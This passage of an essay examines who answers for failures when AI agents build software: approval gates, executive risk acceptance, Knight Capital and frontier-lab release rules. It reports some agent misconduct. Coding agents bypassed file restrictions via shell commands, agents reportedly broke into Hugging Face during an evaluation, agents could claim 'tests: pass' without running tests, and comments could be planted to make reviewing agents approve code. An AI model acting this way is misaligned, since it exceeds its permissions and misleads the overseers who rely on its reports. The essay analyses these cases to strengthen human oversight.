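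A mechanical gate can work perfectly and still enforce the wrong condition. In one of Jarmak's own projects, a code change went through six rounds of automated review and scored 950 out of 1,000 for quality, above the threshold of 850. Software can easily check that a score is above a threshold, but passing that check doesn't show that the score has anything to do with the failures people care about. The gate was supposed to save human attention for the changes that needed it, but Jarmak did not record how much time it saved or how many defects got past it.

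An attentional gate fails when the reviewer clicks without looking or when nothing depends on the click. If the shop's engineer rejects a change but the release script never checks the decision, the engineer has only given advice, whatever their job title. To give the engineer causal power, the shop has to connect the attentional gate to a mechanical one that blocks any change the engineer hasn't approved.

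Jarmak checked whether two such controls really worked, and found that both could fail open. A gate fails open when something it depends on breaks and work passes through unchecked. (A gate that fails closed stops the work instead, which is safer but can be very inconvenient.)

One control was an approval queue meant to reserve certain decisions for people. When components were missing, scripts could run without waiting for a person. The queue also did not validate how it built commands, so a reviewer could not be sure that the command on the screen was the one that ran. The other control was meant to block any code change until someone had reproduced the failure that the change was supposed to fix. It stopped enforcing this rule if a program it needed was missing from the machine. The project recorded this weakness and did not count the control as protection.

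These findings cover only one author's own systems, so they don't show how common such faults are. Jarmak also rates the published evidence on human gates as weak. Still, the cases show that a gate can appear on a company's diagram and be installed on its machines without stopping anything.

Who owns a failure depends partly on whether the engineer approved the change that caused it. If a change slipped past the shop's approval queue because a component was missing, the engineer never approved it. The first owner to examine is whoever maintains the queue, or whoever decided that work should continue when it breaks. If the engineer approved one command and a different one ran, the approval covers only the command the engineer saw.

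A company can find such faults by removing each component of a gate in turn and then trying rejections, timeouts and expired approvals. Jarmak advises doing this in a contained environment, because a failed test on a live system could cause the damage the gate is meant to prevent.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

A gate that works technically still depends on the person's judgment. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and compared the human oversight they call for with research on how people actually use algorithms.

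| What the policy does | Number of policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Even token human involvement can avoid the restriction |
| Stresses that people keep their discretion | 14 | People often follow wrong advice and overrule good advice |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | None defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients help little or are very hard to achieve |

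Research shows that people reviewing software's recommendations can trust them too much or wrongly overrule them. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which led to more detention. Explanations do not reliably help, because they can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong.

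Green also sees a deeper difficulty, which is that governments adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green's second objection is that requiring a person to make the final decision lets leaders and vendors blame that person when something goes wrong. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a plainly incorrect face match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the chief reported that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly but considers the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to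 put such a system into use.

The four conditions support this kind of split in responsibility. The detective is responsible for deciding to rely on the match alone, because they could have looked for other evidence before the arrest. They are not responsible for the choice of system, which they did not make.

Green would require an institution to show that people can perform the oversight before relying on it. Jarmak agrees but doubts that the bleak findings carry over to software. A code reviewer can read the exact change, run tests, look at the history and delay the release. A judge looking at a risk score has no comparable test, since nobody can yet know what the defendant will do.

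This is a good reply. Green's evidence also has exceptions, such as a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overruled many of an algorithm's errors. But the advantage of code review depends on the reviewer having enough time, which is doubtful when agents produce a lot of code. Many approvals are also very different from code review, because a box appears in the middle of a task with a command the agent has proposed, and the user clicks yes or no.

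### What 290 reports of damaged files show about approval

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied what happens around these boxes. They collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents misused their access to files or could have done so. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated effect. Most come from issue pages where users report software problems. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

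Each report was assigned one or more causes. The model was a cause in 168 reports, and the harness, the software that runs the model's commands, was a cause in 218. Problems with user review were a cause in 105, or 36 percent. In 80 of the reports, a user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often through a setting called "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). In 31, the approval prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. Some reports are in both groups.

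One of the prompts came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user asked it to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. It also included an option to stop asking about that editing command, so a single click could approve later edits that the user had not seen. Short commands can be just as obscure, because approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains.

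The figures do not show how often approval fails, because nobody counted the sessions in which a user refused a dangerous command or nothing went wrong. People are also more likely to report spectacular losses. The study leaves out cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action, which is where the user would most clearly be the owner. A finding that user review "contributed" to a failure identifies a cause, which is not enough to blame the user.

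When the prompt was uninformative, it is seldom fair to hold the user responsible. The user with the setup script had no reason to suspect anything, and the prompt left out the fact that mattered. Whoever designed the prompt is the first party to examine. But a user who faces a plainly unreadable command knows they don't understand it and can still refuse. If they approve it, they are responsible for taking the chance, though less so if most prompts look like this and refusing them all would make the agent useless.

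Users who turned on automatic approval can be held responsible for that decision. Anyone who lets an agent act unchecked on their only copy of a project can foresee that it may delete something. They did not choose the particular deletion, though, and Zhong and colleagues found that users accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Responsibility is shared by a designer who offers only those two options and by an employer who sets deadlines that staff can meet only by switching the prompts off.

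In the other 185 reports, user review was not among the causes, and there is usually no approval for which the user can be held responsible. Some users had prohibited the action in advance. In 77 of the 290 reports, the agent could get around a restriction through the command line, for instance by using a shell command to read a file that its reading tool was not allowed to open. A user who sets such a restriction has only a pseudo-option, so the search for who is responsible should start with the harness.

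Better designs are possible, which strengthens the case for holding the designers of poor ones responsible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files they affect. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Delayed review can't undo a password leak, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

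### What an approver can own

An approver can be held responsible for a decision if they could have understood it and could have stopped it. Both conditions concern what was possible at the time, so carelessness and a dislike of conflict are not excuses. By this standard, the shop's engineer who saw only a green tick and a two-line summary is responsible at most for trusting the summary.

The engineer's approval covers only the version they saw and the risks that a competent person could have found in the material provided. It does not cover a command that changed afterwards, or a pattern across hundreds of individually reasonable decisions.

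This leaves some failures that no approver can be held responsible for. For these, Baum and colleagues propose "strict moral answerability", under which the person on whose behalf an agent acts must answer for what it does, even without being at fault. Their reason is that this person could have taken precautions earlier, by setting the agent's purposes and limits and listing the situations in which it must stop and ask.

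Answering for something in this sense does not imply blame, so it is close to having to give an account, one of the five meanings of "responsible" set out at the start. It also depends on a different kind of control, which is control over the agents' goals, permissions and deadlines. The head of the product usually chooses these, not the engineer at the gate, and may therefore have to answer to customers for the late payments even if the engineer did everything right.

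## What executives own when they approve a release or accept a risk

The engineer at a human gate decides whether one piece of work is good enough to move on, while an executive decides whether the organisation will accept the remaining risk. The shop's engineer might find in testing that one late payment in a thousand still goes astray, but only someone with authority over the whole product can decide whether the shop will accept that failure rate.

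An executive also sets the conditions for every approval lower in the organisation. Wang and Liu count human attention among the resources that an organisation has to budget when it delegates work to agents, along with computing power, tools and time. The head of the product decides how many engineers review changes, what the agents may access or modify, and when the release must be ready. If one engineer has an afternoon to review forty changes, the head of the product has limited how carefully the engineer can check each one.

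### Who has to accept a change

Wang and Liu classify organisations by their responsibility anchors, the people or formal roles with authority to accept or reject residual risk. In a single-centre organisation, one final anchor decides for the whole product and can overrule everyone else without changing the rules. In a multi-anchor organisation, at least two anchors each control a domain, and neither can normally overrule the other.

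The number of workers doesn't determine the number of anchors. A founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty is still the only anchor, while two engineers can form a multi-anchor organisation if each has a veto the other cannot remove. Adding approval steps doesn't create anchors if one manager can waive them all.

Before anyone can accept a change, it has to be eligible. Wang and Liu list six failures that prevent this, $R_1$ to $R_6$: an undecided requirement, work beyond the agents' authority or budget, an untraceable origin, too little evidence, poor preparation for release or recovery, and a missing or invalid responsible party. For a change $x$:

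$$\text{Eligible}(x)\iff\neg(R_1\vee R_2\vee R_3\vee R_4\vee R_5\vee R_6)$$

Let $K$ be the set of anchors whose acceptance the organisation's rules require for this change. Then:

$$\text{Accepted}(x)\iff\text{Eligible}(x)\wedge\bigwedge_{k\in K}\text{Accept}_k(x)$$

The large ∧ means that every anchor in $K$ has to accept, so an anchor who hasn't answered holds up the change just as one who refuses does. $K$ can differ from change to change. A new button colour, for example, might need only the product anchor's acceptance.

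In a single-centre shop, $K$ contains only the head of the product. Wang and Liu also work through the order-status change for an organisation where orders and payments are separate domains, each with its own anchor.

| State | Is there a valid payment anchor? | What the anchors have done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Yes | Both have accepted | The change can enter the product |
| Pending | Yes | The order anchor has accepted, and the payment anchor has not | The change is eligible but has to wait |
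| Invalid | No | Nobody can validly accept for payments | The change fails on $R_6$ and is not eligible |

The state matters if the shop releases the change anyway and late-paying customers lose their money. In the accepted state, both anchors answer for the risk they took on. In the pending state, the first person to examine is whoever released the change without waiting, since the payment anchor had agreed to nothing. In the invalid state, the search should start with whoever was supposed to appoint a payment anchor. (Wang and Liu do not discuss blame, so these conclusions are an extension of their model.)

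In this model, an executive cannot make a poorly tested change eligible just by being willing to go ahead. In the last version of the late-payments example, the head of product knew that customers would lose money and released the change for a weekend sale. If the written requirement promised those customers an order or a refund, the evidence contradicted it, and the change was not eligible for the head of product to accept. The honest course would have been to rewrite the requirement first to say that late payers lose their money. Executives should have to put this in writing because few would want to sign it.

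Eligibility also depends on the facts at the time. If the bank doubles its confirmation time after the anchors have accepted, somebody has to check the change again.

The model leaves out conditional acceptance, substitute approvers and emergency overrides, all of which an executive may want when a release is urgent. It also records each acceptance as a yes or no, so an anchor who signs without reading the evidence still satisfies the formula. The rules also have to put the right anchors in $K$. If the shop treats expired orders as purely an order matter, nobody will ask the payment anchor.

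Wang and Liu present the model as a theory that still needs empirical testing, and they use the order system only to illustrate it. There is no evidence yet that organisations following the acceptance rule have fewer failures.

### What an executive needs to see

An executive's acceptance of a risk means little unless they know what they are accepting. Raftari warns of "nominal approval", in which a person routinely confirms an agent's recommendation without examining its scope, evidence or alternatives. As a remedy, he proposes an authorisation record that the responsible people sign before an agent starts work. He designed it for cybersecurity evaluations like those of 2026, but most of its entries would suit the shop.

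| Entry in the record | What the shop might write |
|---|---|
| Objective | Unpaid orders expire, and everyone who pays receives an order or a refund |
| Model and version | The exact models behind the planning, worker and quality agents |
| Approved targets, tools and credentials | The order and payment code, with no access to live customer accounts |
| Duration and budget | Two weeks, with a spending limit |
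| Monitoring | A daily comparison of payments received with orders and refunds |
| Stop conditions | Any payment that has led to neither an order nor a refund after 24 hours |
| Responsible roles | Who can stop the release, who tells customers, and who leads the repair |

Raftari wants the people who sign to also test the stated limits themselves before the work begins. While the agents run, software checks each consequential action against the scope they signed and can halt the run. After an incident, work resumes only once the responsible team has tested the correction.

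He also requires a named person or accountable role to approve the agent's scope, know how the organisation observes its actions, have a practical way to stop it, and accept responsibility for investigation and repair. These requirements overlap with the conditions for effective oversight at a human gate, but add the last duty.

A way to stop the agent is useful only if it works in time. Raftari suggests comparing the shortest time in which an agent could do harm with the time that people need to prevent it. In symbols, a human stop can prevent the harm only if:

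$$t_{\text{alert}}+t_{\text{decision}}+t_{\text{stop}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

An executive can compare how quickly an agent can cause a loss with how quickly staff can react, without reading any code. If an agent can empty an account in two minutes and the shop needs twenty to react, a person watching a screen will not protect the account. The shop has to either use software that blocks the action beforehand or accept that it may lose the money.

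The record describes what the agents may do. To accept a risk, an executive also needs to know which faults remain, whom they could hurt and what they could cost. Raftari proposes putting some of this in a separate risk case, which would set out any disabled safeguards, the outsiders who might be harmed and the plan for telling them.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The head of the product could similarly accept the late-payment risk on the written assumption that fewer than ten customers a week pay late. If the number rises to fifty, the acceptance lapses, and the original signature doesn't cover the larger loss.

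Raftari has not tested his framework empirically and expects some of the controls to be expensive. A full record for every small code change would probably be excessive, so keeping one makes most sense for agents that can affect customers or outside systems.

### Who is in a position to refuse

Even a well-informed executive may be unable to refuse. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that organisations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody can say no. They define control as identifiable people being able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome, and having to answer for failing to do so. A working off switch is not enough, because someone must also have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use it.

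They would ask every organisation who can stop a system and who answers for letting it go ahead. A proper answer has to include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. An organisation that has never tried its stop should say so.

Rosenbacke and colleagues base their model on the rocket launch, in which each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Wang and Liu's acceptance rule follows the same logic, but it lets a formal role serve as an anchor, while Rosenbacke and colleagues require a person whom others can later ask to explain the decision. Requiring a person is better for finding out who answers for a failure, because roles change hands and a later holder can't explain a predecessor's reasons.

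A right to refuse does little good if people can lose their careers for using it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. They want someone to challenge each consequential decision before the executive makes it, and that person's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. The record then shows whether the executive accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge.

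When an executive approves a release or accepts a risk and it turns out badly, reviewers should judge the decision by what the executive knew at the time and how the executive handled any warnings. Otherwise executives may avoid reasonable risks to protect their records, as a surgeon might keep his death rate low by refusing to operate on the sickest patients. Under this standard, an executive can defend a reasonable decision that had a bad result, but not one made by ignoring a warning without giving a written reason.

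To judge an executive gate, Rosenbacke and colleagues consider it more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge than to count refusals. Refusals are a poor measure because a high number can indicate either careful supervision or bad work further down. If the shop's head of product has approved 200 releases and never altered one after an objection, the shop has little evidence that the gate has any effect.

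Approvals also remain in force after circumstances change. An agent keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on, and it retains the instruction without the reason behind it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a register that gives every agent an owner, a one-line purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. When the date arrives, the agent stops unless someone renews it. The organisation then has to decide again whether to accept the risk, perhaps after the only person who understood the agent has left.

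Much of this argument is by analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms, from juries to product recalls. They acknowledge that each was built for something slower than frontier AI, and that the governance theories they draw on do not show that their measures will work. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for decision review. Still, their test is easy to apply, and an organisation that can't name anyone with the power to stop a release has found an important problem with its executive gate.

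### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Long before language-model agents existed, an American stockbroker had a failure in which its software acted faster than anyone could stop it. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's automatic router took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the market. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on the servers. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

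In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the switch that formerly activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required anyone to.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received orders with the switch on and started the old function. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

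From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. They had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on the emails.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair the router while it traded. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

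Several ordinary controls were missing:

- a second person to check the installation
- a comparison of the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it
- a limit for the whole firm that blocked further orders automatically
- instructions for disconnecting a system that was malfunctioning

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight also had an earlier chance to examine its controls in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether its systems could send other kinds of mistaken orders.

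The technician made the most visible mistake, but the SEC's case was about the controls that should have caught it. A company with eight servers can expect someone to miss one eventually, and its managers decide whether to have controls that would catch the mistake.

### The chief executive's certificate

The failure broke the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a rule made for this kind of risk. The rule requires stockbrokers to maintain suitable controls and review them at least once a year. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review has taken place.

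Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. According to the SEC, this was an unintentional drafting error that went unnoticed by the chief executive, who had relied on a report containing certificates from eight senior employees. The report had a similar error, and all eight believed that Knight was complying. The SEC counted the defective certificate as one of Knight's violations.

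Knight's reviews were a more serious problem than the wording, because better wording would not have reduced the losses on 1 August. The reviews mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Nine people therefore signed in good faith, although no one had investigated the most important risk.

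The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first action under the rule. Knight agreed to pay without admitting or denying the findings, and also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The rule had given the chief executive a personal task, but the SEC brought the case against the company and penalised it for how badly that task was done.

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those areas, a regulator can act against the manager personally, provided it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

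In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its outsourcing properly. The regulator did not have to show that he wrote the faulty software or knew about each defect. The same standard could work for AI agents, since it depends on what a manager did to control an area, not on whether the manager foresaw a particular action.

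### Who releases a frontier model

The companies that develop the most capable AI models also require executive approval for releases, but mostly under rules they wrote themselves. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group assesses residual risk and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to the company's *Updating Our Preparedness Framework*. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, can approve or reject the group's recommendations.

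A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. It can delay the release of a major model until OpenAI has resolved safety concerns, according to the company's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025). In Wang and Liu's terms, the committee could be a second anchor if the chief executive really cannot overrule it.

The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, gave the final decision on deployment to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the board. The third version, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that these will give the company's reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the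 risks. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's summary of the changes.

OpenAI and Anthropic ask their decision-makers to accept different things. Under its governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level unless further safeguards reduce it enough. Anthropic weighs risks against benefits and no longer promises that, whatever competitors do, it will reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An Anthropic executive can therefore justify a release partly by how other companies behave. This makes the requirement in Anthropic's policy to publish the reasoning important, because outsiders can then challenge the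 comparison.

Neither arrangement gives an outsider the power to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues find that no frontier developer has yet described who outside the company can stop anything. They propose independent supervisors with authority to halt certain actions, paid from a common fund so that no company could punish a refusal by withholding money. This might still fail, because supervisors may not use their powers. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

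Executives at AI developers also have no close equivalent of the British duty to take reasonable steps. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. Both place their main duties on the developer as a company, and a regulator can't use either to fine the head of an AI laboratory as the British regulator fined TSB's former executive.

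Executives at these companies can nevertheless refuse, at least on paper. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations, so it could hold back a model that the group considers safe, or release one with weaker safeguards than the group wanted. In the second case, leadership would plainly own the decision, and the board committee's power to delay the release would be the remaining check inside the company. By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, a power to stop a release is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it.

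Release approval also comes late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, when nobody was asking for approval to release the model publicly. The executive decisions that mattered were about the test environment, the reduced safeguards and whether to continue after the first warnings. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and that the record has to include the earlier ones that made it inevitable.

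### Signing what one cannot check

Executives can object that this is too much to expect of them. The head of a large organisation reads only a few pages about a system that took months to build, and has no way to repeat the tests. The people who wrote those pages may have reasons to make them reassuring. The case of Knight's chief executive strongly supports this objection, because the chief executive sincerely believed eight colleagues who were also sincere.

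The usual reply is that executives own the system of controls, not each decision made within it. Knight's chief executive had to certify that the company had suitable controls, not that a technician had updated the eighth server. Anyone could have asked what would stop the router if it went wrong, and whether anyone had tested that safeguard. After the case, an SEC official said brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

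The reply is mostly right, but it fails if the executive knows the system of controls only through another summary. Knight's chief executive received eight certificates, but they were only more opinions, and none was a test. In fairly little time, the head of the product could have someone plant a fault in a trial release and see whether it appears in the summary, watch a colleague stop the service, and speak directly to whoever objected most strongly.

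The executive's responsibility then depends on what they did. If the head of the product made such checks and a fault still stayed hidden, they must explain the failure to customers but deserve little blame. If they never tested the controls, they are negligent under the standard described earlier, even if all the documents they signed were reassuring.

The objection that executives see only summaries doesn't apply to decisions they make themselves. A head of product who cuts a review from a week to an afternoon knows how much time the reviewers will lose, and can ask them beforehand what they will have to leave unchecked.

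## What happens when agents produce work faster than people can check it

Romanchuk and Bondar argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) that when agents produce work much faster than people can check it, nobody can be responsible for the individual decisions, even if a named person approved every one.

In a given time, agents generate $G$ decisions that need approval, and a person can properly check $H$ decisions. $H$ is the person's verification capacity. To check a decision properly, the reviewer has to understand what the change does, what it could affect and how risky it is, not just see that the automated tests passed.

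### When authority and capacity come apart

Romanchuk and Bondar say a person has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to make it and the organisation recognises them as the decision-maker, whether or not they understand it. A person has capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what the decision involves and how it could go wrong. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to original material such as the code, so even an expert lacks it for a change they have no time to read.

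A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision $D$ when the decision has taken effect and no person or body $E$ has both:

$$\text{Vacuum}(D)\iff\text{Occurred}(D)\wedge\forall E:\neg\big(\text{Authority}(E,D)\wedge\text{Capacity}(E,D)\big)$$

The symbol ∀ means "for every", so a single person with both authority and capacity is enough to prevent a vacuum. Romanchuk and Bondar think that one must eventually arise under five conditions:

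1. Agents can generate decisions faster than any fixed number of people can check them.
2. Each decision needs a formal human approval, such as a signature.
3. Nobody has the role of owning a whole batch of decisions.
4. The organisation puts more pressure on people to be fast than to be thorough.
5. The organisation assigns authority decision by decision, and not for the batch or the system as a whole.

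Romanchuk and Bondar's argument covers only decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong, such as releasing code or making a payment. They expect a responsibility vacuum even if the agents, the tests and the reviewer all do exactly what the organisation requires.

### One engineer and ninety changes

Suppose an engineer at the shop reviews code for six hours a day and needs 20 minutes to check a change properly. Six hours is 360 minutes, so $H = 360/20 = 18$ changes a day. As long as the agents produce no more than 18, the engineer can understand each one. The shop then adds agents until they produce 90 changes a day. Now $G/H = 90/18 = 5$, and the engineer has 360/90 = 4 minutes for each change.

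Romanchuk and Bondar allow for some slack, because people can work a little faster than usual and still understand what they approve. In their model, review fails when $G > \tau H$. The threshold ratio τ (tau) depends on the reviewer's experience and tools and on how complex the decisions are. Reviewers cross the threshold when they have less time per decision than they need to understand it. Romanchuk and Bondar give no value for τ. If the engineer could still understand a typical change in 10 minutes, τ would be 20/10 = 2, and the shop would cross the threshold at 36 changes a day.

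In four minutes, a reviewer can read a summary and see that the tests passed, but doesn't have time to check the new code against the bank contract and notice that it mishandles late payments.

Whether the engineer spent 20 minutes or four minutes on a change, the approval log contains a name, a time, the word "approved" and a list of passed tests. Romanchuk and Bondar use the term "ritual review" for approving work without understanding it, and they point out that nothing in the organisation's process distinguishes this from a real review.

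The entry for a single approval doesn't show how busy the engineer was, but the entries for the whole day would show 90 approvals in six hours. An investigator should therefore look at everything the engineer approved that day, as well as the change that failed. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations routinely track approvals per hour and the time reviewers spend on each request. They also suggest estimating how many faults reviewers miss because of a heavy workload. To do this, the organisation plants known faults among the requests and compares the number reviewers catch under their normal load with the number they catch when they have enough time.

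### Why more tests can mean less checking

After a failure, companies often add automated tests. Most software companies already use continuous integration (CI), in which software builds the product and runs tests on every change. When all the tests pass, the reviewer sees a green light.

Romanchuk and Bondar claim that adding tests can make a responsibility vacuum more likely. Each new test gives the reviewer another result to look at but no more time. Checking that a test passed takes a second, while reading the code takes many minutes, so a reviewer under pressure spends more of the available time on test results. Over the following months, reviewers also become less familiar with the code and need longer to understand a change, so $H$ falls.

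Suppose the shop goes from 10 tests to 40. CI still checks only what somebody thought to specify, so 40 passing tests don't show whether the requirement left out late payments, even though they look more convincing to the engineer than 10.

Some evidence supports the first part of this claim. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents tended to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests.

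However, tests can also reduce the reviewer's work. If the 30 new tests reject 40 faulty changes before the engineer sees them, $G$ falls from 90 to 50. If one of them reliably covers refunds, the engineer can skip that part of the code and $H$ rises. Romanchuk and Bondar's conclusion assumes that human capacity stays fixed, and they measure neither effect. Jarmak describes studies in which people checked AI output more thoroughly when checking took less effort, or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. A test that shows the engineer where to look may therefore improve the review, while one that only reports a pass may well make it worse. The effect also depends heavily on whether the shop uses the time it saves to review more carefully or to take on more changes.

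### The chain of excuses

When an incident reveals a responsibility vacuum, investigators find that everyone has a reasonable excuse. The reviewer approved the change because every CI check had passed, and one of those checks passed because the agent had reported that its tests succeeded. In Romanchuk and Bondar's example, the check is a line of code that searches the agent's output for the words "tests: pass", so it would pass even if the agent had printed those words without running any tests.

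The orchestrator had marked the task as finished. In Romanchuk and Bondar's example, it does this if the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the agent has confirmed this at least twice. None of these conditions checks whether the code works. They conclude that the chain never reaches anyone who both authorised the change and could have understood it.

The same thing can happen outside software development. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in companies' multi-agent systems, describes a "verification vacuum" in which each participant's record refers to someone else for a required check. The case may still close with a signature, even though there is no evidence that anyone did the check.

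Romanchuk and Bondar go too far when they call responsibility in this situation "structurally undefined". Nobody may have understood the ninetieth change, but someone decided that one engineer would review 90 changes a day, and someone else decided to accept an agent's own report as a test result. Each had the authority to make that decision and could understand it without reading any code, just as the head of the product can see that 90 changes a day is more than 18. It makes little sense to blame the engineer at the end of the chain, though an engineer who knows that four minutes is too short for a review should say so.

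### Weak points in the argument

Romanchuk and Bondar present a model with schematic examples and no data from real organisations. They argue that measuring τ is unnecessary because, for any fixed $H$, a large enough $G$ will exceed the threshold. That is mathematically correct, but a company would still need a value for τ to know whether it has crossed the threshold.

They also describe the change at the threshold as sudden, like a phase transition, with no partial checking beyond it. This seems to assume that reviewers divide their time evenly among the changes. The shop's engineer could instead check the 18 riskiest changes properly. Only those 18 of the 90 changes would then have an owner in the full sense.

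The best evidence that lack of time harms review comes from patent offices. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on patent examiners who got less time per application when they were promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. This supports the idea that rushed reviewers become lenient, but it doesn't show a threshold.

The most important assumption is that checking does not become much easier. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that it already has. He agrees with Romanchuk and Bondar that people who must review everything agents write end up rubber-stamping it, but proposes that independent agents do the reviewing. An agent can read the whole file, its history and all the tests, correct a fault and run the tests again, at any hour. People would review only changes that agents flag as uncertain, high-risk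 changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility. If agents could handle 75 of the shop's 90 daily changes, the engineer would have 15 left to review, within the limit of 18.

Monperrus reports no new experiment, and much of his evidence is that agents can solve known software problems, which is different from noticing unreported ones. He acknowledges that a reviewing agent may miss a defect and approve the change without any sign of doubt, so he suggests requiring several independent agents, perhaps using different models, to agree. The mixed evidence on correlated errors discussed earlier makes this a weaker safeguard than he hopes. He also acknowledges that a reviewing agent may share the security blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, and suggests using models that specialise in security. An attacker can also hide an instruction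 in a code comment telling the reviewing agent to approve the change, and Monperrus grants that no defence fully solves this.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people instead stop reviewing individual changes and check the decisions and contracts that software compares each change against. There are far fewer of these, and they are short and change less often. At the shop, the engineer would check the rule that everyone who pays gets an order or a refund, and software would test all 90 changes against it. The proposal, which the paper labels as opinion, depends on somebody having written the right rule.

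Romanchuk and Bondar answer such proposals by saying that better tools can raise the threshold but cannot remove it, since agents can always produce more. Naito's mathematics helps to test this answer. He multiplies the number of items $V$ by the time $L$ that each takes to review, and compares the result with the available reviewing time $C$. Proper review is possible only if:

$$V\times L\le C$$

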